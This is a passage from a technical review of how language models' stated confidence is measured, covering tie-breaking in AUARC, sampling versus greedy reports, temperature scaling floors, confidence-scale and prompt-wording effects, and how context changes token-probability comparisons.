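Agreement among four answers can take only a few values, so it often ties, and it falls from first place to last. The score for token confidence, which almost never ties, doesn't change. Merdjanovska and colleagues examined the public code of earlier papers and found that researchers commonly use the straight-line method, often because a popular software library offers it as the general way to compute an area. Published AUARC figures for stated confidence may therefore be too high.

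They recommend stepwise interpolation, which is clearly the better rule for the constant report, but it is biased against any signal with ties. Suppose a model writes 95 for half of its answers, of which 80 percent are right, and 60 for the other half, of which 40 percent are right. Its stepwise AUARC is 0.70. Adding a tiny random amount to every number, so that no two are equal but every 95 stays above every 60, provides no new information and leaves AUROC at 0.71 on average. But AUARC rises to 0.74, because the evaluator can now stop at any rejection rate.

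So a method can gain 0.04 on this measure just by providing more distinct values. Merdjanovska and colleagues found an improvement of 0.023. Some of it probably reflects better discrimination, since AUROC also rose slightly, but breaking ties at random, a control they don't report, might have produced much of the same gain.

The paper's practical example, on SST-2, allows a rough comparison. A user wants 98 percent accuracy and rejects the reviews with the lowest confidence. With the printed numbers, rejecting 23.6 percent of the reviews gives an accuracy of 97.9 percent, and the next possible threshold rejects 39.7 percent. With weighted digits, the user needs to reject only 28.1 percent. The published percentages imply that 140 reviews lie between the two thresholds, all with the same printed confidence, and that seven of these are misclassified. Rejecting 24 of the 140 at random would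 on average also bring accuracy to 98 percent, at a rejection rate of about 26 percent.

In that example, the order within the tie was no better than chance, though with only seven errors, a single one could change the result. Finer resolution is still useful if a system needs a threshold at a particular place. The gain in discrimination was small, at 0.009 AUROC.

### Greedy and sampled reports from the same model

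The study by Merdjanovska and colleagues also compares one greedy report with the mean of four reports sampled at temperature 1. They did this for Qwen3-32B and for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without a reasoning stage before the answer:

| Model | AUROC, one report | AUROC, mean of four |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.661 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 0.659 | 0.688 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.691 | 0.705 |
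| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 0.707 | 0.719 |

AUROC is higher with averaging in all four rows, by 0.012 to 0.029, while ECE gets worse by a few thousandths. However, the model generated a new label in each of the four replies, so the mean may combine confidence in "positive" with confidence in "negative". Part of the gain could come from disagreement between the labels or from the extra rounds of reasoning, so these figures can't isolate the effect of reading more of the number distribution.

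Averaging also matters less here than in the example with questions A and B. In that example, 95 was the most likely number for every answer, so greedy decoding lost any difference in confidence between them. Qwen3-32B's printed numbers already separated some of its right answers from its wrong ones, so there was less to recover.

In *Beyond 0–100*, a study mainly about confidence scales, Dai and Wang (2026) tested how the M-ratio changes when a single sampled report replaces the greedy one. The M-ratio compares how well confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well the model performs on the task itself, and higher is better. They ran GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick on MMLU at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 1. On the usual 0–100 scale, the M-ratio fell as the temperature rose, from 0.94 to 0.93 to 0.91 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.84 to 0.83 to 0.81 for Llama 4 Maverick.

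These losses are small, and their direction is what one would expect if a single draw mostly adds noise to a greedy number that is already informative. The numbers became slightly more varied, with GPT-5.2 choosing a multiple of five 88 percent of the time at temperature 1, down from 94 percent. Dai and Wang describe no averaging over repeated draws, so the check doesn't show what an expected value would have added.

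A stable score under sampling also doesn't show that noise in individual confidence reports is harmless. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports five separate runs of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, sampled at temperature 0.6. On TriviaQA its average AUROC was 0.767, with a standard deviation of only 0.001 between runs, which shows that the noise largely cancels out over a large set of questions. But noise can lower a score without making it vary. In a large enough test built from questions A and B, single draws would give an AUROC of about 0.675 in every run, even though averaging ten draws would raise it to 0.97.

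The same experiment also shows that a wider range of confidence values need not improve ranking. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model without the reasoning training, used mostly two confidence values and reached an AUROC of 0.769. The reasoning model used a wider range and scored 0.002 less. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* attributes the difference to that wider range, but a gap this small hardly needs an explanation, and if ties count as half, extra values lower AUROC only when they order formerly tied pairs wrongly more often than correctly. The reasoning model was much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.070 against 0.129.

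Confidence reports may stay bunched even when they are sampled. Wang and colleagues drew ten full responses per question from three small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, on a collection of mathematics problems. Most of the confidence values were still a few high numbers, for both right and wrong answers, and fewer than 5 percent were below 0.5. Saturation in these models is therefore a property of the distribution, not just its peak, and they are overconfident under this prompt even when sampled. The mean of the ten values might still rank the answers better than a single value, but this result doesn't show whether it would.

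### When one token has nearly all the probability

Sampling becomes impractical when the distribution is very concentrated. If 95 instead had a probability of 0.99 on question A and 0.999 on question B, with 60 taking the rest, ten draws per question would most likely all be 95. A tester would need more than 500 draws per question for the difference between the two means to be twice its standard error. Raising the temperature to 2 would reduce this to about 120, if the model gave no probability to any other token.

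In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) asked up to 20 models to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and used the letter's probability as token confidence. Many of the models tuned to follow instructions put nearly all their probability on one letter whether or not it was right, although most of Mistral's models did not. The researchers argue that changing the temperature can't help in such cases, and they ran no experiments at other temperatures. They explain in an appendix that once the gaps between the raw scores are so large, the differences among them are mostly noise, which a different temperature merely rescales.

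This argument is untested, since they kept every decoding setting constant. It concerns answer letters and the "true" or "false" token of P(True), although the same reasoning would apply to a confidence number. Its weak point is the premise that the remaining probability is noise. Someone with access to the probabilities could compute expected values of 94.65 and 94.965 in the example above, and AUROC would treat that difference the same as one of 30 points. If the small probability on 60 were consistently larger after mistakes, expected-value decoding would still detect it.

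A distribution this collapsed doesn't by itself show that the model has lost all discriminative signal, though Müller and colleagues write that it has. They computed AUROC but did not use it to evaluate the methods, because their subject was calibration. A customer with only a text interface has little chance of recovering a signal this faint, but a tester with full access should check whether it is there.

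### Temperature scaling is a different operation

Researchers also use the word "temperature" for a correction that they apply after the model has reported its confidence. The terms are easy to confuse, and *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) even describes ordinary sampling temperature under the heading "Temperature Scaling". Temperature scaling, in its usual sense, leaves the token probabilities alone. It takes the finished confidence $c$ and rescales it:

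$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(c)}{T}\right), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The evaluator chooses $T$ on a set of questions with known answers so that the rescaled confidence fits the model's accuracy as closely as possible. With $T = 2$ a report of 0.95 becomes 0.81, and with $T = 10$ it becomes 0.57. Questions A and B still get the same value as each other, because both had a printed 95 and the correction does not use the probability the model assigned to 60.

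Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves the general point. Any strictly increasing correction keeps the answers in the same order, with the same ties, so AUROC doesn't change. Shen also derives a limit on calibration itself. If a report is above 0.5, its logit is positive, and dividing a positive number by $T$ can never make it negative. The rescaled confidence therefore stays above 0.5 at any temperature. For a model that always reports more than 0.5 and is right less than half the time, this means

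$$\mathrm{ECE} > \tfrac{1}{2} - \text{accuracy}$$

Shen tested eleven open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two multiple-choice datasets. In eight of the 22 model-dataset combinations, temperature scaling left the ECE within one percentage point of this floor. Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, answered 22.4 percent of the questions correctly on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Its floor there was 0.276, and the best temperature left an ECE of 0.283.

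Platt scaling avoids the floor by adding a constant to the rescaled logit, which lets confidence drop below 0.5. For Gemma 3 1B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Platt scaling reduced ECE from 0.687 to 0.030, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.262. AUROC was 0.516 before and after either correction.

Shen also used greedy decoding and no token probabilities. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters had AUROCs near 0.5, and as with Cacioli's seven, it is unknown whether the distributions behind the printed numbers would have done better. The weights are public, so a tester could find out with little compute by giving each model its own answer again and reading the probabilities of the confidence numbers, without sampling. Gains like those in the larger models, between about 0.01 and 0.03, would not turn an AUROC of 0.527 into a useful error detector. But the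 larger models depended less on a single number, so a model that prints 95 or more nine times out of ten may not show gains of that size.

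## Prompt wording and the confidence scale

A decoder can recover only what is in the model's distribution over confidence numbers, which depends partly on the prompt. Models' reports cluster heavily on round numbers, for example. Dai and Wang gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models 3,136 questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K (a set of grade-school mathematics problems). They prompted each model to state its confidence as an integer from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up between 78 and 92 percent of its reports. GPT-5.2 reported 95 for 42 percent of the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68 percent.

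The round numbers that models favour depend on the scale. They tend to use multiples of five on a percentage scale and tenths on a scale from 0 to 1. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of machine translation, found that two models used at most eleven levels on the 0-to-1 scale, although it allows any number of decimals.

Greedy decoding is not the only cause of this clustering. In the two open-weight models whose token probabilities Dai and Wang examined, more than 92 percent of the probability they measured was on multiples of five. They suggest that the clustering comes from how often these numbers appear in training text. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

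### A scale from 0 to 20

Dai and Wang then changed the upper end of the scale and kept the rest of the prompt the same, adding a seventh model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They scored each scale by the M-ratio, their measure of how efficiently confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-30B | Mean of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 0–10 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
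| 0–20 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The 0–20 scale scored highest for every model, beating the usual percentage scale by 0.03 to 0.08. It has 21 integers, as many as there are multiples of five from 0 to 100, so it gives no extra resolution to a model that rounds percentages to fives. But it does weaken the habit of choosing multiples of five. On MMLU, GPT-5.2 chose them 61 percent of the time on the 0–20 scale, down from 94 percent on the percentage scale. Its reports were about as varied as if it had used seven values equally often, up from three.

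More varied reports do not necessarily rank answers better, so the case for the 0–20 scale depends on the M-ratio. This ratio comes from signal detection theory, in which $d'$ measures how well a person tells two kinds of stimulus apart. Meta-$d'$ is the value of $d'$ that would account for how well the person's confidence separates their own right and wrong decisions, and the M-ratio is meta-$d'$ divided by $d'$. A value of 1 means that confidence draws on all the information behind the decision.

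Dai and Wang compute meta-$d'$ by cutting the confidence reports into high and low:

$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

$H$ is the share of right answers with high confidence, $F$ is the share of wrong answers with high confidence, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The paper's formula for $d'$ is the same as its formula for meta-$d'$, except that the cut between high and low confidence is at "the model's own Type-1 decision criterion", which the paper doesn't specify. If both formulas used the same cut, the ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$ would be 1 for every model. If the cuts differ, the ratio compares two measures of the same confidence reports and doesn't separately account for the model's performance on the questions. The paper's results fit this reading. Dividing meta-$d'$ by the ratio gives a $d'$ of 2.00 for GPT-5.2 and 1.97 for Qwen3-30B,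 although one answered 81 percent of the questions correctly and the other 68 percent.

The position of the cut matters too. Dai and Wang name two cuts, at 0.90 and 0.95 of the scale, but don't state in their tables which one they used. GPT-5.2 most often reports 95, which counts as high confidence under the first cut and low confidence under the second. Suppose a model reports 100, 95 and 90 for 50, 40 and 10 percent of its right answers, respectively, and for 20, 40 and 40 percent of its wrong ones. Its meta-$d'$ is 1.03 with the lower cut and 0.84 with the higher. This difference of 0.19 is more than twice the 0.08 that GPT-5.2 gained from the shorter scale.

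AUROC needs no cut, but the paper gives it only for the 0–100 scale, and two of the values there can't be right if ties count as half. According to the paper's own tables, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for about 60 percent of its wrong answers and 72 percent of its right ones. No right answer can beat a wrong answer that already has the highest possible confidence. Even if every other comparison went perfectly, AUROC would be at most

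$$0.40 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.72 \times 0.60) \approx 0.62$$

The paper reports 0.79. The same problem affects Qwen3-30B. Software that counted ties as full wins could produce such figures, but that is a guess. GPT-5.2's 78 percent accuracy on GSM8K is also surprisingly low for a frontier model on grade-school problems, so the grading may have marked some right answers wrong.

The size of the improvement in calibration depends on how the answers are binned. On MMLU, GPT-5.2's ECE fell from 0.082 on the long scale to 0.054 on the short one with equal-width bins, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins holding equal numbers of answers. Llama 4 Maverick shows the same pattern.

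Dai and Wang checked whether the advantage of the 0–20 scale survives other conditions. For GPT-5.2, it was exactly 0.03 at three temperatures, with a prompt that assigned the role of a forecaster, and with the end labels reversed. They take this as a sign of robustness, but sampling noise alone should make the five results differ a little. The clustering is well established, since many other models show it, but the advantage of 0–20 is only a reasonable hypothesis.

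All of these models now have successors, and there seems to be no published comparison of the same kind on the newer models. The nearest later evidence comes from a different task. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models short stories containing several percentages and asked for a probability that Bayes' rule determines exactly. With smaller scales, the models' estimates matched a percentage from the story much less often, but they were further from the right probability. So changing the scale can break a model's habit with numbers without making its estimates more accurate, at least for judgments of this kind.

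### Raised floors and odd ranges

In another experiment, Dai and Wang kept the top of the scale at 100 and raised the bottom. Raising it to 20 made no significant difference. When they raised it to 60, the M-ratio fell for all six models, including GPT-5.2, which dropped from 0.92 to 0.69.

The scoring may account for some of this fall. Dai and Wang rescale every report to between 0 and 1 before applying the cut. A report of 95 becomes 0.95 on the usual scale but 0.875 on a scale from 60 to 100, because 95 is 35 points up a 40-point range. With a cut at 0.90, the same report therefore counts as high confidence on the usual scale but low confidence on the other. If the imaginary model above wrote the same numbers on both scales, its meta-$d'$ would drop from 1.03 to 0.84 while its AUROC stayed at 0.71.

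But the models did not write the same numbers. The middle 90 percent of GPT-5.2's reports covered 12.4 points on the usual scale and less than 3 points on the scale from 60 to 100. The models' reports clustered towards the top of the available range instead of spreading across it, so some of the loss is probably real.

Odd ranges such as 0–73 and 14–86 weakened the preference for round numbers without removing it. Multiples of five still made up 72 to 77 percent of GPT-5.2's reports, and its M-ratio fell to about 0.85. The range 3–38 caused more trouble because 9 to 21 percent of reports, depending on the model, fell clearly outside it. An evaluator has to either discard those replies and lose data or decide what a confidence of 60 means on a scale that ends at 38.

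### What the number is supposed to mean

Prompts also often leave the meaning of the confidence scale vague. A model guessing at random on a question with four options will be right about a quarter of the time, so "no confidence at all" could reasonably mean either 0 or 25. Some prompts label points in between, such as the one in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), which describes 70 as "moderately confident". A model that follows this literally will write 70 whenever its confidence is moderate, whether or not 70 percent of those answers are right.

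Yang and colleagues made the first broad comparison of such choices in 2024, with 10 datasets, 11 models and 17 prompts. They wanted to explain why, in 2023, Tian and colleagues had found that stated confidence was well calibrated while Xiong and colleagues had found the opposite. When Yang and colleagues ran a prompt from each study on the same models and questions, Tian's prompt gave better calibration, especially in large models.

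This supports their view that the prompts caused much of the disagreement, but it doesn't show which words were responsible. Tian's prompt asks for a "best guess" and "the probability that it is correct" between 0 and 1, while Xiong's asks for an answer and "your confidence in this answer" between 0 and 100. The two prompts also specify different reply formats.

The effect of better prompts depended on model size. Asking for the probability that the answer is correct, instead of a confidence score, was the simplest change and the most useful one for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Adding examples or requesting several guesses made these models' confidence less reliable, but both changes helped the larger models, from 32 billion parameters up to GPT-4o. The best prompt combined the probability wording, a longer explanation of what the score should reflect, and five examples. With it,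 the larger models' confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points (an ECE of 0.07). Across all 17 prompts, models with at least 70 billion parameters had an ECE of around 0.1, so careful prompting reduced the error by perhaps 3 points, although the two figures cover slightly different sets of models.

Two details of the method make these results harder to interpret. First, the basic prompt asks for a percentage, while the probability version asks for a number between 0 and 1, so the comparison changes both the scale and the wording. Yang and colleagues also made the comparison within Tian's prompt, where the scale stays the same. Second, in the tests with examples, they removed every reply whose confidence matched a number in the examples. The smallest model, Gemma 1.1 2B, copied these numbers especially often. The filter is sensible for studying confidence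 that isn't copied, but someone who uses such a prompt in practice will get the copies too.

On a confidence scale from 0 to 10, a prompt with example scores of 5 and 6 may give different results from one with 9 and 10. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tried several settings for the example scores and selected 5 and 6 for one prompt and 4 and 5 for another. A reader who sees only the final prompt won't know how much searching went into it.

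### One guess or several

Tian and colleagues also used a prompt that asks for four guesses, each with a probability, to make the model consider alternatives before committing to an answer. If a question has only one right answer, the probabilities of four different guesses can't add up to more than 1, so a model that gives its second guess 0.3 should give its first no more than 0.7. However, the model can still produce probabilities that exceed this limit. Yang and colleagues found that the four-guess prompt helped large models and hurt small ones.

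Jhang ran a related test on more recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, comparing one estimate of a probability with a weighted average of five estimates from a single reply. The five were estimates of the same quantity, not five candidate answers, and the models were not rating their own answers. Using five estimates had no general benefit. In one task, the prompt said that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the correct reply was 100. Here, five estimates reduced the error of Claude Sonnet 5.5 by about 4 percentage points but increased that of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by almost 11.

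In a follow-up experiment, Jhang separated the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them in the average. On problems with an exact answer from Bayes' rule, asking for weights along with the estimates increased the average error by 2.75 points because the longer request changed the estimates themselves. Once a model had supplied weights, using them in the average instead of ignoring them changed the error by only 0.05 points.

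This result may not carry over to prompts that ask for several different answers. But it shows that an evaluator can't assume a more elaborate prompt will reveal more, even in recent models.

### Asking with the answer or afterwards

Most of the prompts so far ask for the answer and the confidence in one reply. This avoids a second request, but *Same Answer, Different Confidence* points out that changing the confidence request can then change the answer too. The extreme case is in Cacioli's study of seven small models, *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), where accuracy collapsed under a ten-category prompt and confidence could not be measured.

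Asking for confidence in a second request keeps the answer fixed, but the evaluator must decide how to present that answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares showing the answer as the model's own earlier reply with having the user supply it alongside the question. As the title states, models are overconfident in the answers that appear as their own. An evaluator who pastes an answer into a fresh conversation may therefore get a lower confidence rating than one who continues the original conversation, even though the question and answer are the same.

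### Stable numbers and stable rankings

Other evidence suggests that wording matters much less. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, whose size is unknown. The others have 7 to 123 billion parameters. They asked each model for its confidence after it answered and measured how much that confidence changed when they reworded the prompt. Their robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence across wordings, on a 0–1 scale.

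Ten wordings of the request for an answer gave a score of 0.986, a typical spread of 1.4 points out of 100. Seven wordings of the request for confidence gave 0.913, a spread of 8.7 points. That is fairly small, given that the seven included three numerical scales, the words "probability", "confidence" and "certainty", and two lists of phrases. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less stable, particularly when choosing a phrase from a lettered list.

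The first score was likely to be high because Xia and colleagues left the confidence request unchanged in that test and counted only the wordings that led to an equivalent answer, so the model received almost the same text each time. An average can also hide large changes. In one of their examples, a Mistral model answered titanium under all ten wordings, with a confidence of 1 for five of them and 0 for the other five. If 3 percent of questions changed this much and the rest didn't change at all, the score would still be 0.985.

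A model that writes 95 every time gets a perfect 1, so the score can't show whether the wording affects which answers get more confidence. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested this directly in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They obtained confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a decision to answer or pass. The rank correlations between the three formats were 0.126, −0.069 and 0.247, far below the minimum of 0.60 they had set in advance for a stable measure.

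The answer-or-pass format changes more than the wording because it adds stakes. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass scored zero, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two-thirds. The models reported a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 numeric replies, yet they passed in 27 percent of those cases. A low correlation between the formats is partly due to saturation, since so many reports were at the top of the scale that there was little ranking for another format to reproduce.

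These findings don't contradict those of Xia and colleagues, because spread and ranking are different properties. Take four questions and three prompts:

| Question | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 95 | 95 | 60 |
| 3 | 95 | 95 | 60 |
| 4 | 100 | 95 | 80 |

Between prompts A and B, the robustness score is 0.99, but the rank correlation is −0.33 because a different question stands out under each prompt. Between A and C, the score is only 0.84, although the questions stay in the same order. Replacing A with C would leave AUROC unchanged but lower average confidence by about 31 points, which could make a badly overconfident model calibrated.

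Conflicting findings about prompts can therefore all be correct. Yang and colleagues mostly measured calibration, which changes with the level of stated confidence, so wording made a clear difference. Xia and colleagues measured the spread of the confidence scores, which must be small when nearly all of them are high. Neither result shows whether a better prompt would help a saturated model rank its answers. To test this, an evaluator needs the AUROC under each prompt, ideally for the same set of answers.

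Rewording the question is a harder test than rewording the instructions, since it can also change which facts the model retrieves. Xia and colleagues changed only the instructions. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, tested eight models from the Falcon and Mistral families on paraphrased questions and statements, and found that confidence was often unstable between versions with the same meaning.

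Confidence can also be too stable. When Xia and colleagues sampled several answers to one question, the models' stated confidence differed little between answers with different meanings, with an average effect of 3 to 8 points depending on the dataset. At most one of two conflicting answers is usually right, so confidence in them should often differ by much more. A high AUROC doesn't rule this problem out. Xia and colleagues simulated a confidence value that depended only on the difficulty of the question, and it reached an AUROC of 0.83.

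## Stated confidence against token probability: the same answer in different contexts

The wording of a prompt also changes token probabilities, which researchers often use as the standard for judging stated confidence. A common argument is that a model must have information about its errors that it can't put into words, because its token probabilities separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than its stated confidence does.

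*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two models of about 2 billion parameters on photographs of food, some degraded, by asking them to pick the dish from four options. The average stated confidence of one model, Qwen2-VL-2B, stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 whatever the condition of the photographs. On clean photographs, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49, compared with 0.92 for its token probabilities.

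These figures are based on very few mistakes. Qwen2-VL-2B got 99 of 100 clean photographs right, so the 0.92 is the share of right answers that had a higher token probability than the one wrong answer. In severe low light, where the model made 78 errors, stated confidence had a higher AUROC than token probability, 0.68 against 0.62. Token probability did clearly better under heavy glare, where the model made 13 errors, so the difference may well be real in some conditions. But Ferdous used one prompt template per model, chosen in a pilot on five items, and acknowledges that the template may partly explain the near-constant numbers.

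A larger test would still leave open which text should come before the answer when the tester reads its probability.

### One answer in three contexts

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Hankyeol Kim and Pilsung Kang measured how much the text before an answer affects its token probabilities. They tested five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets (TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and part of MMLU), for a total of 20 settings. Each model answered a prompt introduced in *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which asks for the shortest possible guess and the probability that it is correct. Kim and Kang then placed the same answer after different texts and read its token probabilities each time, keeping its stated confidence and correctness label fixed.

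Suppose a model has answered "Canberra" to a question about Australia's capital and stated a confidence of 0.95. In the bare context, the user's message is the question followed by "Answer:", and the model's reply opens with "Canberra". In the second context, the word "Answer:" moves from the end of the user's message to the start of the model's reply. In the third, the user's message is the full request for a guess and a probability, and the reply begins with "Guess:", as it did when the model produced the answer. The stated 0.95 is the same in all three, but the probability of "Canberra" is not. These are the averages over the 20 settings:

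| Text before the answer | Mean token confidence | Token AUROC | Stated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| Question, then "Answer:" in the reply | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.702 |
| Prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

A researcher who read the token probabilities after a bare question would conclude that stated confidence is a much better signal than probability. By the common argument, the models' words would then contain information that their probabilities lack. A researcher who read the probabilities after the prompt that generated the answers would reach the opposite conclusion about the same answers.

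The size of the AUROC gap between stated confidence and token probability averaged 0.145 in the bare context, and moving to the generating prompt shifted the gap by 0.189. Under ECE, the gap averaged 0.304 and shifted by 0.287. The better signal changed in eight of the 20 settings under each metric, counting only changes that the confidence intervals support. Counting all changes, it changed in 13 settings under AUROC.

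The shift in ECE partly reflects the overall level of the scores. Token confidence was mostly too low after a bare question and too high in the generating prompt, while stated confidence was too high throughout. The shift in AUROC means the context also changed how the answers ranked by confidence.

### Why the ranking changes

Since mere rescaling leaves AUROC unchanged, the prompt must do something other than raise all the token scores together. One way this can happen is through the form of the reply. The probability of "Canberra" as a complete reply is a product:

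$$p(\text{Canberra}) = p(\text{short reply}) \times p(\text{Canberra} \mid \text{short reply})$$

After a bare question, a chat model may put most of its probability on a full sentence, such as one that begins "The capital of Australia". How much is left for a short reply can vary from question to question for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right. With invented numbers for one right and one wrong answer:

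| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer, given a short reply | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Bare question: probability of a short reply | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Bare question: token confidence | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Instruction to be brief: probability of a short reply | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Instruction to be brief: token confidence | 0.88 | 0.49 |

The wrong answer ranks above the right one after the bare question and below it after the instruction, so no increasing function can map 0.09 to 0.88 and 0.20 to 0.49. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this competition between wordings before chat models were common.

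Kim and Kang also checked for rescaling directly. They recalibrated the token scores separately within each context, which removes any difference due to an increasing rescaling of the scores. The Brier score was still 0.196 after a bare question and 0.170 in the generating prompt. A correction fitted in one context and applied in the other gave a worse Brier score in all 20 settings, whichever context it was fitted in.

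### Which part of the prompt matters

The generating prompt differs from a bare question in several ways. It asks for a short answer, gives an output template, requests a probability, and has the reply start with "Guess:". Kim and Kang separated these by scoring the same answers after four versions of the user's message and two markers at the start of the reply:

| User's message | AUROC after "Answer:" | AUROC after "Guess:" |
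|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| Full prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Full prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 |

Most of the improvement comes with the instruction to give only a short guess, which fits the explanation above. Changing the marker helps when the question stands alone but makes almost no difference after that instruction. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the reply, without changing any words, lowers AUROC from 0.568 to 0.549.

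Asking for a probability doesn't improve the ranking. It changes AUROC by −0.002 with "Guess:" and by −0.033 with "Answer:". So the better token scores in the generating prompt don't come from asking the model to assess itself. The request does raise the mean token score with "Guess:", from 0.663 to 0.732.

How much each edit contributes depends on the order of the edits. The instruction adds 0.109 if the marker is already "Guess:" and 0.173 if it is still "Answer:". Kim and Kang therefore don't assign a share of the shift to each part of the prompt, but the instruction is the largest step in both orders.

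Another possible explanation is that the generating prompt has an unfair advantage, because greedy decoding chose the tokens that were most probable in that prompt. To test this, Kim and Kang had the models answer again with only the instruction to be brief. The new answer differed from the old one on about 60 percent of the questions. Token AUROC for the new answers was highest, at 0.775, in the prompt that had produced them. But it was also much higher in the "Guess:" context (0.730) than after a bare question (0.573), although neither had produced the answers. Using the generating prompt therefore raises AUROC somewhat, but it can't account for most of the difference.

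A tester also has to decide how to combine the probabilities of an answer's tokens. Three contexts and two ways of combining the probabilities make six reasonable protocols. In 17 of the 20 settings, stated confidence has the higher AUROC under some of these protocols and token confidence has the higher AUROC under others. These are point estimates, and some of the differences are small, but a researcher who doesn't report the protocol leaves out a choice that can reverse the result.

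Scoring the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own answer is less defensible, because a system in use has no reference answer to score. In the generating prompt, scoring the reference raises token AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783, because the reference tends to be probable when the model has answered correctly and improbable when it hasn't.

### Answers supplied by the tester

The number a model states also depends on more than its chance of being right, including the scale and wording effects covered in the previous section. Kim and Kang studied the effect of the answer itself by starting the model's reply with an answer they chose and letting the model fill in the probability.

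TriviaQA accepts several wordings of each answer as correct. When the main wording and the first listed alternative differed, the models gave the main wording 0.152 more confidence. The main wording is closer to what the models write themselves, so they may be responding partly to how familiar the wording is.

The models distinguished right answers from plausible wrong ones only weakly. For each question, Kim and Kang compared the models' confidence in the reference answer with their confidence in a wrong answer from another model. The reference received more confidence in 32 percent of the pairs, the same in 46 percent and less in 22 percent. Counting ties as half, the reference scored higher 55 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Answers taken from unrelated questions received an average confidence of only 0.183, so the models did react to answers that made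 no sense.

That 55 percent is much lower than the AUROC of 0.702 for the models' confidence in their own answers. The two figures cover different answers, and the pairs come mostly from harder questions. Still, part of an ordinary AUROC can come from models being less confident on hard questions. Comparing two answers to the same question removes that effect, and confidence then does little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

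On questions they had got wrong, the models gave their own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one. They weren't told who had written each answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* varied the apparent author. Across six models, stated percentages averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, with differences from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B. Presenting the answer as the user's also improved calibration, but the models rated all four options of each question, three of them wrong, so lowering every rating would tend to improve calibration without improving discrimination.

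### Multiple choice, base models and larger models

The choice of context matters much less when the model sees four options and replies with a letter. Whichever signal had the higher AUROC with the bare question also had it with the generating prompt, and AUROC shifted by 0.043 on average. ECE shifted by at most 0.057 for four of the five models. For Qwen3.5-9B, it shifted by 0.148 on MMLU and 0.343 on SciQ, and the reason is unclear.

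A single-letter answer can be worded in few other ways, which may explain why most models were more stable. However, the bare multiple-choice prompt also included an instruction to give only a letter, the kind of instruction that had made the most difference in the free-text test. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Multiple-choice tests have such problems too. A tester can encode the space between "Answer:" and the letter as a separate token or join it to the letter. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that joining them reduced the ECE of Gemma 3 4B on MMLU from 0.074 to 0.017 and raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 72B on another benchmark by more than 11 percentage points. Kim and Kang's contexts also differ in this way, because the answer follows a space only when the reply begins with a marker.

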